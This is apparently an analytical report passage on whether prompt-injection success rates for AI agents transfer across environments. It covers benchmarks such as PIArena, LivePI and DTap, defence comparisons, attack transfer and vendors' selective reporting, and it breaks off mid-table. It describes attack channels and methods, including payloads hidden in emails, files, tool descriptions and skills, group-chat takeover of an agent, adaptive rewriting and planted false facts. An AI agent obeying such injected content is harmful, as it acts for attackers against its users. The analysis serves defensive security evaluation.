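She is right, provided the pilot takes place at the hospital. The claim is then about one fixed environment, so τ drops out of the calculation and more runs do help. If the hospital measures an ASR of 4.7% in 2,000 runs, it should use the interval of 3.9% to 5.8%. Hardy and colleagues found a similar contrast in capability tests. The reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a model together with the software around it), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Bounite and Iklassov treat the order of the tool list as irrelevant to a general claim about an agent, but as part of what is being tested when the claim concerns a deployment that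 fixes the order.

But the objection doesn't help a buyer who is reading about somebody else's pilot. And a local result holds only while the environment stays the same. The hospital's environment changes somewhat if the provider replaces the model with a new version, a department connects the assistant to the appointments system, or attackers start using a technique that the testers didn't have. If an upgrade typically shifts the log-odds by 0.5 in either direction, a measured 4.7% becomes a range of about 1.8% to 12% after the upgrade. Large organisations also usually have more than one environment, and a pilot on the hospital's email assistant is weak evidence about the agent that writes code for its IT department.

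### When a result can be carried over

A measured rate is easiest to apply to an environment that matches the tested one in everything that affects the rate. To check for a match, a buyer needs a full description of the test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims state the versions of the model and the software around it, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary, which separates what the system trusts from what it doesn't. The conditions of a public contest will rarely match a buyer's environment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) warns against reading its own success rates as measures of security in real deployments, because participants spread their efforts unevenly over the models.

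Some protections work for reasons that don't depend on the environment. If the network blocks every outgoing connection that isn't on an approved list, a payload can't open an unlisted one, whichever model reads it. This mechanism carries over to the next environment, but an engineer still has to confirm that the customer has switched it on and that the attacker has no other route, such as NVIDIA's chat window.

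A single successful attack is also a reason to test other systems for the same weakness. After the Cornwall test, any firm with a booking assistant has good reason to check whether its own assistant can alter a database, even though the test doesn't measure how often that would happen elsewhere.

Patterns sometimes carry over to a new environment better than rates do. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's environments to predict whether a model would be more vulnerable to payloads in tool results or in tool descriptions in the fourth. They were right 76.9% of the time, with an interval of about 60% to 92%. The behavior of one company's models was little help in predicting that of another's. Relative effects may also carry over better than absolute ones. In the electricity trials, the variation between sites was 57% greater when Allcott measured savings in units of electricity instead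 of percentages. Even in percentages, the largest effect was five times the smallest.

When none of this applies, a small local test is more informative than a large one elsewhere. With τ at 1, someone else's pilot only narrows the hospital's ASR to between about 0.3% and 45%, however many runs it included. If the hospital did 200 independent runs itself and measured an ASR of about 4.7%, the interval would be roughly 2.5% to 8.7%.

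## What tests across several environments have found

If success rates vary between environments, a defence that does well on one benchmark should do worse on another. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published defences on four agent benchmarks. Some, like PISanitizer, remove suspected instructions from a text before the model reads it. Others, like PromptGuard and PIGuard, only detect them. SecAlign++ is a model retrained to resist injected instructions. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

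| Defence | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% | 1.4 |
| PISanitizer | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% | 13 |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 6% | 1% | 37% | 37 |
| DataSentinel | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% | 20 |
| DataFilter | 0% | 8% | 3% | 27% | undefined |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% | undefined |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% | undefined |
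| SecAlign++ | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% | undefined |
| Attention Tracker | 1% | 6% | 1% | 0% | undefined |

Someone who tested only on InjecAgent would have approved all eight defenses, since none let through more than 5% of attacks. PISanitizer and PromptArmor made no difference on WASP. The ratios are rough because the rates are rounded to whole percentages, so PromptArmor's ratio could be anywhere from about 24 to 75.

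Only SecAlign++ and Attention Tracker kept attack success rates below 10% in every environment, and both made the model much less useful. With SecAlign++, the agent completed 7% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 56% without a defence. In a separate test on documents containing no attacks, Attention Tracker cut the model's average score from 74% to 15%.

The four benchmarks differ in their models and test methods as well as their environments. The agent ran on a small Llama model in InjecAgent and on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. For WASP, Geng and colleagues showed the model one saved web page per case and used a model to score an intermediate step of the attack. Any of these differences could explain PISanitizer's jump from 3% to 38%.

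The AgentDojo and AgentDyn results are easier to compare, because both tests used GPT-4o and the same style of payload. From AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no defence's ASR changed by more than 11 percentage points. The share of tasks completed changed much more, falling from 38% to 6% with PromptArmor and from 68% to 25% with DataFilter, although it rose slightly when no defence was used. Some of AgentDyn's tasks depend on legitimate instructions in outside text, and these defences probably remove some of those along with the malicious ones. PromptArmor's ASR was lower on AgentDyn, so a buyer who looked only at ASR would think it did better there.

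### The same model with different documents

PIArena's largest test varied the task but kept the same model (Qwen3-4B) and the same four kinds of attacker goal: a phishing link, an advertisement, a false notice that the user's access had expired, and a fake system error. The 13 datasets covered questions about short passages, summaries of long reports, searches and code. An attack succeeded if the attacker's content appeared in the reply.

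With payloads that combined several well-known tricks, PromptGuard lowered the ASR from 97% to 0% on a set of questions about short passages. On a set of long government reports, it lowered the ASR from 89% to 83%.

Document length probably explains much of this. One dataset, HotpotQA, appears in a short and a long version. PromptGuard cut successful attacks by 84% on the short version (from 70% to 11%) and by 15% on the long one (from 33% to 28%). PIGuard's reductions were 74% and 24%. A vendor that ran its pilot on short support tickets could truthfully report stopping nearly all attacks, while the same filter might give almost no protection to a law firm whose assistant reads long contracts.

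DataSentinel appeared to do better on long documents, but it was also rejecting harmless ones. On the long version of HotpotQA, only 1% of attacks got past it, but these rejections cut the model's score when there was no attack from 54% to 13%.

Attack success rates with a defence can differ widely between environments partly because the rates without it differ. When the payload simply stated the attacker's request, the ASR with PISanitizer was 2% on the long version of HotpotQA and 25% on the government reports, about 12 times as high. Without a defence, the rates were 14% and 85%. PISanitizer therefore reduced the ASR by 86% on HotpotQA and 71% on the government reports, which is a much smaller difference. Different undefended rates don't explain PromptGuard's results in the same way, because its relative reduction also fell sharply.

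### The same attacks through different channels

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked one real deployment through seven channels. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that can use a person's files, messages and accounts, on a rented server. They gave it live test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models.

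| Channel | Attacks per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (three apps) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Gist | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

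The rows for email, local documents and Gist are the most useful for isolating the effect of the channel, because each combines the same ten techniques with the same five goals. GLM-5 followed 6% of the attacks in emails, 50% in local files and none on Gist. It was safer than GPT-5.3-Codex for email but more vulnerable for local files. The channel may not be the only cause of these differences, because the user's request also had to change to lead the agent to a file or web page.

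The failure in group chat came mostly from OpenClaw's code rather than the models. Zhao and colleagues read the code and found that it gave messages from group members the same label as the user's own requests, while text from tools got a different one. A stranger in the chat could therefore give the agent orders even without permission to message it privately.

This flaw changes the comparison between models. Of the 18 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. For a firm that keeps its agent out of group chats, the relevant success rates are 3 in 154 attacks (1.9%) for Opus 4.6 and 31 in 154 (20%) for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex looks 2.5 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.6 over all 169 attacks, but ten times as vulnerable when group chats are excluded.

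Zhao and colleagues ran each attack once and give no confidence intervals. They warn that four repository attacks are too few for a precise rate. They also built a defence from an input filter and an action checker. With GPT-5.3-Codex, none of the 169 attacks succeeded against this defence, though attacks also counted as failed if the checker sent the action to a person for approval. The defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But they had written seven of the checker's rules to protect the resources in this deployment, such as the wallet, and they say they aren't claiming general protection.

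### Claude Opus 4.6 in coding and on a screen

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows an even larger gap between coding and graphical computer use. According to VentureBeat, attacks in a coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. In graphical computer use, where the model looks at a screen and controls a mouse and keyboard, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

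The last two percentages, 78.6% and 57.1%, match 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the sample was that small, the 95% interval for the 78.6% runs from about 52% to 92%. The gap from coding is still far too large to be chance, but a drop from 11 to 8 could easily be due to chance. The coding and computer-use tests also used different tasks and attacks, so the gap can't be attributed to the screen alone.

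Safeguards helped much more in a web browser. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web page summarising Anthropic's results for a later model, gives success rates for Opus 4.6 of 80.4% without safeguards and 7.4% with them. That is a relative reduction of 91%, compared with 27% in graphical computer use. A customer who read only the browser result would greatly overestimate how much the safeguards help on a desktop.

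The same system card describes a similar unevenness in safeguards against users who ask for something harmful, as opposed to planted instructions. Anthropic had an older model, Opus 4.5, review the test results for Opus 4.6, and the review concluded that safeguards looked "meaningfully less robust" in graphical computer use than in conversation. Anthropic called the review largely fair. The finding suggests that what a model learns about refusing in one setting may not fully carry over to another.

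Most of the gap has closed in later models. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that about 0.4% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview in computer use, and adaptive attackers broke only one computer-use scenario with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Safeguards were presumably on in that test, since attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios without them.

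Coding had looked perfectly safe on Opus 4.6 but was the weakest of the three settings for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 resists injections better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in all three settings, so the result probably reflects harder coding attacks since February, not a less secure model. A firm that had relied on the February figures to give coding agents looser permissions than desktop agents would still have had to reconsider within six months.

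### How much depends on the model

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a Gray Swan competition, tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, and attackers broke every model at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. Rates varied much less by type of work: 4.8% for agents that call tools, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

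The model therefore seems to matter more than the setting, but the effect of the setting depends on the model. Although computer use was safer than tool use on average, it was more dangerous for both the weakest model and the strongest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest, failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts. Opus 4.5, the strongest, failed in 1.1% and 0.6%, respectively.

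The competition tested the models without their vendors' filters. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names. In nearly every scenario, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's reply showed no sign of it, so the rates would have been higher under a looser definition.

PIArena's comparison is simpler, because it tested every model on the same dataset and payloads with no added defence. The attack success rate ranged from 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 92% for GPT-4o. These rates are far higher than the competition's because PIArena's attacks only had to change the text of an answer, whereas most of the competition's attacks had to make an agent take a harmful action.

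### Fourteen kinds of work

For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack, in 14 domains. They sent 1,998 indirect attacks to several agents and used programs to check whether each attack achieved its goal. The table compares two of the agents in six of the domains.

| Domain | Gemini 3 Pro in Google ADK | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code |
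|---|---|---|
| Travel | 84.2% | 11.7% |
| Code | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Finance | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Medical service | 49.1% | 51.7% |
| Research | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| Windows | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| All 14 domains | 55.7% | 25.2% |

The Gemini agent's highest attack success rate in any domain was six times its lowest. Overall, attacks were about twice as likely to succeed against the Gemini agent as against Claude Code. In travel they were seven times as likely to succeed, but in medical service they were slightly less likely. A hospital that chose Claude Code based on the overall figures would have gained nothing in medical service, the domain closest to its own.

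These results also give an estimate of τ, the spread between environments in the two-level model. The standard deviation of Gemini's 14 rates is about 1.0 on the log-odds scale, and very little of that is due to chance because each domain had roughly 140 attacks. The hospital's wide interval of 0.3% to 45% was calculated using the same value. But the agent tested had no separate security product, and adding one could make the spread larger or smaller.

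Part of the spread comes from differences in the attacks, because each domain had its own goals, tools and entry points. Attacks on the Gemini agent worked 26.7% of the time when the payload was in ordinary content such as an email, 63.4% when it was in a tool's description, and 83.3% when it was in a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of job. A domain with more attacks through tool descriptions or skills would look more dangerous even if its services were no weaker.

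A low ASR can also reflect an agent that can't do the work. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an ASR of only 9.3% in the customer-records domain, but it completed only 4.2% of the ordinary tasks there.

Chen and colleagues argue that for most agents the software around the model does more for security than the model. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's agent software to OpenClaw lowered the ASR for indirect attacks from 46.7% to 35.6%. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 inside OpenClaw then lowered it to 17.7%, so changing the model made the bigger difference. Their argument fits the results better when the user is the attacker. In those tests, changing the software lowered the ASR from 58.8% to 38.6%, and changing the model then lowered it to 28.9%. Several of the researchers work at Virtue AI, a security company.

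### How much depends on the payloads

Changing the payloads can matter more than changing the environment. In PIArena's test on documents, PISanitizer let through an average of 4% of the attacks that combined known tricks, and at most 8% on any of the 13 datasets. With the same model and tasks, it let through 86% of adaptive attacks, in which a small model kept rewriting each payload until it worked or the attempts ran out. Without a defence, the two kinds of attack succeeded 72% and 99% of the time, so the adaptive attacks were stronger to begin with, but that difference is far too small to explain a rise by a factor of about 20. PISanitizer comes from Geng's own group, which had no reason to understate how well it works.

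PromptGuard's attack success rate against the combined tricks ranged from 0% to 83% depending on the documents, and its average rose from 25% to 92% against adaptive attacks. There is no general rule about whether the model, channel, task or payload matters most. A pilot that varied only one of these can't show how a product responds to changes in the other three.

### Attacks that work in many places

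The evidence so far suggests that although results hardly carry over at all, many attacks do. The competition's organisers took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and replayed them on all 13 models, plus two others. Of the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Some of the failures were probably due to chance, because each attack was tried only once per model and attacks sometimes failed even against the model they had originally broken.

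Attacks transferred much less often in the other direction. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a vendor builds its list of payloads by breaking a weak model and then runs a pilot for a customer with a strong one, nearly every attack will fail, even if the product does nothing.

A few attacks also worked across tasks. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical payloads that presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, these succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Such broad success was unusual. When the organisers listed the three most successful techniques for each of tool use, coding and computer use, only one appeared on more than one list.

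The DTap results are also evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues tuned their attacks on an agent running GPT-5.1 and kept the ones that worked. Between 18% and 56% of the indirect attacks then succeeded against the other agents, depending on the agent. These percentages don't measure the chance that a new attack will work, because every attack tested had already succeeded against the GPT-5.1 agent.

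Participants in the competition could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so the results may exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models without changes. A real attacker can also adapt attacks this way, so this matters less to a buyer than to a researcher.

### Why failures carry over better than successes

A successful attack shows that there is at least one way in, and the same attack will work in a new environment that has the same weakness, whatever else is different. A product is secure in the new environment only if every way in is closed, including any that exist only there.

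The attacker also has an advantage because only one attack has to work at the hospital, while the product has to stop every attack there. Suppose someone has ten attacks that broke another company's agent, and each has an independent 44% chance of working on the hospital's. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.56^10, or 99.7%. Now suppose a product stopped ten attacks in a pilot, and each has an independent 95% chance of being stopped at the hospital too. The chance that the product stops all ten is 0.95^10, or 60%. In practice the ten attacks would probably share techniques and tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the first figure and raise the second.

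A failure is also easier to trace to a checkable cause. After reading LivePI, an engineer at another firm can check whether her own agent gives group messages the same label as the user's messages. If it does, she should expect the attack to work. She can't make a similar check based on PISanitizer's 3% on InjecAgent.

PIArena shows a weakness that nearly all the defences share. Geng and colleagues planted false facts in documents, instead of instructions, so that the model would give a wrong answer. This worked 81% of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard, although PIGuard had cut the success rate of attacks using known tricks from 68% to 23% on the same dataset. Five other defences let through between 58% and 82% of the false-fact attacks, and DataSentinel let through 44%. Attention Tracker stopped almost all of them, but with it the model answered none of the questions correctly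 even when there was no attack. A false statement contains no instructions for a filter to detect, and that will be true at the hospital too.

The weakness carries over to other environments, but its rate does not. The attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B show that a failure may not carry over at all to a much stronger model.

Researchers who study intrusion detection had this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1998 and 1999, the US military research agency DARPA paid for large tests of software that watches networks for break-ins, using artificial traffic meant to resemble that of an Air Force base. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that the testers had published no evidence that the artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that affect false alarms. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why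 machine-learning detectors were so rarely used in real networks despite extensive research. Part of their answer was that ordinary traffic varies far more than people expect, even within one network. They recommended testing on real traffic from a large network, and ideally from several.

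## Who runs the test and what gets published

The errors described so far can occur even when testers publish everything they find, but a figure can also mislead because of what they leave out. A figure of "98% of attacks blocked" may come from tests with realistic payloads and an accurate judge, but it is still likely to be too high if the vendor ran four campaigns and published only the best.

### The best of four campaigns

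Suppose five vendors sell equally good products, each of which misses 5% of attacks. Each vendor runs four campaigns of 100 independent attacks and publishes the campaign with the fewest misses. If X is the number of misses in one campaign, the average number in the best of four is:

E(fewest misses) = P(X > 0)⁴ + P(X > 1)⁴ + P(X > 2)⁴ + … ≈ 2.9

The probabilities are raised to the fourth power because the lowest of four results exceeds a given number only if all four do. The average published miss rate is therefore 2.9% instead of 5%. The corresponding block rate of 97.1% looks only slightly better than the true 95%, but the vendor has understated the miss rate by about two-fifths.

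A buyer who compares the five published figures will also see differences that don't exist. On average, the lowest of the five miss rates is 1.4% and the highest is 4.4%, so one product seems to miss about three times as many attacks as another. There is a 53% chance that at least one vendor can truthfully advertise a block rate of 99% or more.

| Attacks per campaign | Average published miss rate | Average of the lowest of the five |
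|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 400 | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 3.8% |

Each vendor could remove the bias by publishing all four campaigns together. A confidence interval also gives some protection. If the published campaign has three misses in 100 attacks, the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%, which includes the true rate.

Larger campaigns help much less when each one is a pilot at a different customer. In the earlier model, where the median environment has an attack success rate of 4.7% and τ is 1, a vendor with 20 pilots who quotes only the best one would typically report about 0.8%, even if every pilot measured its own environment perfectly. This effect is in addition to any bias from which customers agree to a pilot. A buyer should ask how many pilots the vendor ran in the past year and request the results of all of them.

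### Stopping early, dropping runs and tuning

A vendor can get a similar effect from a single campaign by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good. Suppose the product misses 5% of attacks, and the vendor checks after every 20 attacks and stops once the measured miss rate is 2% or lower, with a limit of 100 attacks. The vendor has a 42% chance of reporting a miss rate of 2% or lower, compared with 12% if it always ran all 100 attacks. Most of the campaigns that reach 2% or lower would end after 20 attacks with no misses, so a reader who knows the number of attacks has some warning.

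Testers sometimes have good reason to drop a run, for example because the mail server crashed. But if they investigate only the runs that make the product look bad, they will find reasons to drop only those. AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, is an association of security companies and testers. The June draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) proposes that a test case is normally valid only if the attack can do harm with the product off.

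Applying this rule only to missed attacks would distort the result. Suppose 200 of 400 payloads are too crude to work on the unprotected agent. The product stops 196 of these and 160 of the 200 that do work. If the vendor checks only the 44 misses, it drops the four harmless ones, leaving 356 blocks in 396 attacks, or 90%. Checking every payload would leave 160 blocks in 200 attacks, or 80%. AMTSO suggests running each scenario without the product before the test, and preferably again afterwards, in case a model update has stopped the attack from working.

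The vendor can also write a rule for each payload the product missed, run the same set again and truthfully report that the product stopped them all. A vendor should fix what a test finds, but it should publish the figure from the first run or from a new set of payloads.

The vendor also chooses the settings. A filter at its strictest might stop nearly every attack in a test with no ordinary traffic, but the customer would then have to relax it because it blocked too much legitimate use. The block rate and the false-positive rate therefore have to come from the same settings.

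### Who pays and who can withhold the result

The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the payloads | Who configures the product | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor test | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Commissioned test | Usually the vendor | Testing firm, sometimes with the client | Usually the vendor | Often the client decides |
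| Buyer pilot | Buyer, vendor or both | Buyer or vendor | Buyer, with the vendor's help | Often both must agree |
| Public competition | Organiser and sponsors | Participants | Organiser | Organiser |
| Independent laboratory | Laboratory, from fees or sales | Laboratory | Laboratory or vendor | Laboratory |

The last column matters most for selective reporting, because people who can't withhold results can't publish only the best ones. A buyer reading a commissioned test, such as the evaluation Trajectory Labs carried out in 2026, should ask whether the client could have stopped publication. A vendor-funded test with a promise to publish any result can be more informative than an independent test that is published only if the results are good.

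A test's independence also depends on who runs the attacks, not just who pays for it. In Milliman's Cornwall test, DeepKeep both attacked the travel assistant and supplied the firewall that stopped the attacks. DeepKeep may have attacked as hard as it could, but it had a reason to hold back that a third party would not have had. Competitors in a public contest have the opposite incentive, since they earn prizes and status by breaking systems. But they pick their own targets, so their success rates are hard to turn into an estimate for any particular customer.

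Laboratories can select results too. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing laboratory, publishes reports from one of its certification tests only for products that pass, and gives the other vendors private feedback. A reader learns that a product met the criteria but not how many others failed. In June, NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) announced a score of 98.85% for a single network-security product. NSS Labs had used an early preview of a new, tougher methodology, so the announcement included no other products' scores under the same method.

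One remedy is to announce a test before it starts. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out how testers and vendors should behave, and AMTSO says it wants tests to be fair for vendors and transparent for buyers. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a public test plan for AI security products, follows version 1.3 of the standard. AMTSO lists 23 March as the date SecureIQLab gave notice, 4 April as the start date and 20 July as the publication date. Anyone who saw the plan in March could later check whether results appeared and whether the method had changed.

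The standard governs how a laboratory conducts a test but doesn't guarantee that the test is large or realistic. SecureIQLab says its test is non-commissioned and has 32 scenarios. A product that passed all 32 could still fail up to about 9% of similar scenarios, even if the 32 were a random sample.

### How vendors present MITRE's results

The American non-profit MITRE runs a well-known public test of conventional security products, the ATT&CK Evaluations. Its testers imitate the methods of real attackers and publish what each product detected or blocked. MITRE doesn't rank the vendors, so vendors are free to describe the results themselves.

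Eleven companies took part in 2025, and several advertised 100% detection or protection in particular categories, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned after the previous round that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only part of its results, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a competition.

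A perfect score in one category is easy to get if there are enough categories. Suppose a product detects each step of an attack 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, and the test has six categories of eight steps each. The chance of a perfect score is 43% in any one category and about 97% in at least one of the six. Detection scores also don't measure false alarms. MITRE's William Booth told CyberScoop that some products in an earlier round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*).

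Vendors can also choose not to take part. Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. Palo Alto Networks, which had advertised 100% detection of attack techniques in the two previous rounds, said it was directing its testing resources elsewhere. The evaluations take a lot of work, so that may be the whole reason. But because participation is voluntary, a buyer can't assume the published results represent the market. MITRE planned another round for 2026, and Field Effect (2026), a security company, announced in May that it would take part.

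### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a report

The dispute between NSS Labs and the security company CrowdStrike shows why it is hard to decide who should control publication. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike ended the arrangement over the quality of the tests, which had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs then got Falcon through a reseller and tested it for a public report.

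In February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing its report on Falcon. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reported that the court refused, and NSS Labs published a poor grade for the product. CrowdStrike told SecurityWeek that it had cut off the testers' access when it discovered them, and that any results were "incomplete and materially flawed".

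In 2019 the companies settled, and NSS Labs retracted the result. It said that the testing was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features on. If so, the published grade was for a configuration that no careful customer would have used. The settlement was confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the retraction came from re-examining the evidence and how much from the cost of two lawsuits.

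NSS Labs had meanwhile sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. It alleged that vendors were conspiring to avoid independent tests and using AMTSO's protocol to favour testers they liked. A judge dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, according to TechTarget. The judge let the company amend its complaint, but NSS Labs (2019) dropped the case that December.

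Both sides had a valid concern, since a vendor with a veto can bury a bad result, and a laboratory that tests without the vendor's help can set the product up wrongly. A reasonable compromise is to let the vendor check the configuration before the test and publish its objections alongside the results, but not let it block publication. The question is becoming relevant to AI security products, since NSS Labs (2026) released a methodology in April for testing AI protection systems.

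### The AI Risk Quadrant's 83%

Many defences have no public test results. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) assessed 100 AI agents in June and concluded that 83% of claimed defences rested on no public evidence. They based this figure on "defense credits", the points an agent earns for controls such as input filtering and isolation, and counted published research, inspectable code and documented compliance as public evidence.

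Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes an assessment based on public documents, with no attacks on the agents. An automated pipeline of AI models gathered the documents and scored each agent from 0 to 3 on five kinds of defence. People then reviewed the results it had flagged and approved the final list. An agent could score 3 only with publicly verifiable evidence, 2 with detailed vendor documentation, and 1 if the scorer had to infer the control from the agent's design. The scores describe default settings, and Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to score an agent again as they have configured it.

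The 83% therefore measures missing public evidence, and many of those defences may work well. Neelou told Help Net Security that "independent verification" here meant evidence from public sources, not confidential vendor documents. A buyer who has read a thorough test report under a confidentiality agreement may have better evidence than the score reflects. The 17% could also make the market look better than it is, because inspectable code can show that a control exists without showing how many attacks it stops.

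The figure also covers the agents' own defences, so it isn't an estimate for separately sold security products. The scores for input and output filtering, the defences most like those products, are low-confidence. The findings list isolation among the least verifiable defences, but the method page lists it among those scored with high confidence, so it is unclear how well the method handles it. Adversa AI, which led the project and calls it independent, is an AI security company, and all three named researchers list it as an affiliation. Other contributors came from organisations including NIST and Cisco.

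### What a report has to disclose

A report should let readers recompute its headline figure. AMTSO adopted its guidelines for agentic products on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page. The June draft had a useful minimum list for reports: the versions and settings of the product and the agent, the origin of the scenarios, the number in each category, the definition of each outcome, and any departures from the published method. Testers should also report false positives separately and distinguish attacks the product stopped from those the model refused on its own.

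That is enough to understand a test but not always to recompute its result. The list asks for results per category, and a category could hide one scenario that failed every time. A buyer also needs counts for each scenario, all exclusions with their reasons, the dates, the number of other campaigns, and the names of whoever paid and whoever could have stopped publication. None of this has to take up much space. Here is an invented report on a gateway at Maria's firm:

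| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Funding and publication | Vendor paid; testers free to publish any result |
| Campaigns | This one only; plan posted on 20 April |
| Dates | 4 to 8 May 2026 |
| Product | Gateway 2.3, default policy, blocking mode |
| Agent | Mail assistant 1.8, model version of 12 March, temperature 0.7 |
| Payloads | 25 per scenario, written by the testers and unseen by the vendor; same set with product off and on |
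| Exclusions | Mail server failures only, by a rule set beforehand: one run with product off, one with it on |
| Judge | Program that checks sent mail, payment records and the calendar |
| Harmless tasks | 6 of 400 interrupted |

| Scenario | Successes, product off | Successes, product on | Stopped by the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email body: send out the rota | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 22 |
| Attachment: send out the rota | 12 of 25 | 2 of 24 | 15 |
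| Web page: change bank details | 5 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 14 |
| Calendar invitation: delete a meeting | 3 of 24 | 0 of 25 | 9 |

From these counts, a reader can calculate that the attack success rate fell from 30.3% (30 of 99) to 3.0% (3 of 99), a relative reduction of 90%. The block rate was 61% (60 of 99), because many attacks failed without being blocked. If the attack in the excluded run with the product on had succeeded, the attack success rate would have been 4%. The reader can also see that two of the three successful attacks came through attachments, and that the campaign covered only four scenarios.

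### The case for withholding payloads

The invented report contains no payloads, and vendors have good reasons for leaving them out. A published list of working attacks helps criminals, especially if other companies' agents have the same weakness. Competitors can also train their products on the list, which makes it useless for comparing them. AMTSO's draft addresses the safety risk by telling testers to follow responsible disclosure or redact details that could reveal new attacks. It also tells them to keep the raw prompts and logs long enough for vendor review, disputes and, where appropriate, independent verification.

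When a vendor withholds its payloads, nobody outside can tell whether 1,000 payloads are 1,000 wordings of one trick. The vendor can still publish the counts, the techniques and the number of payloads for each. It can also let an outside expert read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. Before the test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the payload file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The hash reveals nothing about the attacks, but an auditor can use it to confirm that the vendor didn't remove the difficult ones afterwards.

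A held-out set gives buyers some of the benefit of published payloads without the danger. A third party keeps the payloads, runs them on every product and releases only the counts. Vendors then can't tune their products on the payloads directly, and buyers get figures for every product from the same attacks. Buyers still have to trust the third party's choice of attacks. A vendor who can submit a new version every week will also learn from the scores which changes help, so the third party has to limit the number of submissions, publish the result of each one and replace the payloads regularly.

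## A worked reading: no successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files, runs commands and reads web pages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would stop asking the user to approve each action. Auto mode uses the two layers described earlier, a scan of incoming tool results and a check on each proposed action. To support the change, Anthropic cited several tests, including one it commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs.

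| Item | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
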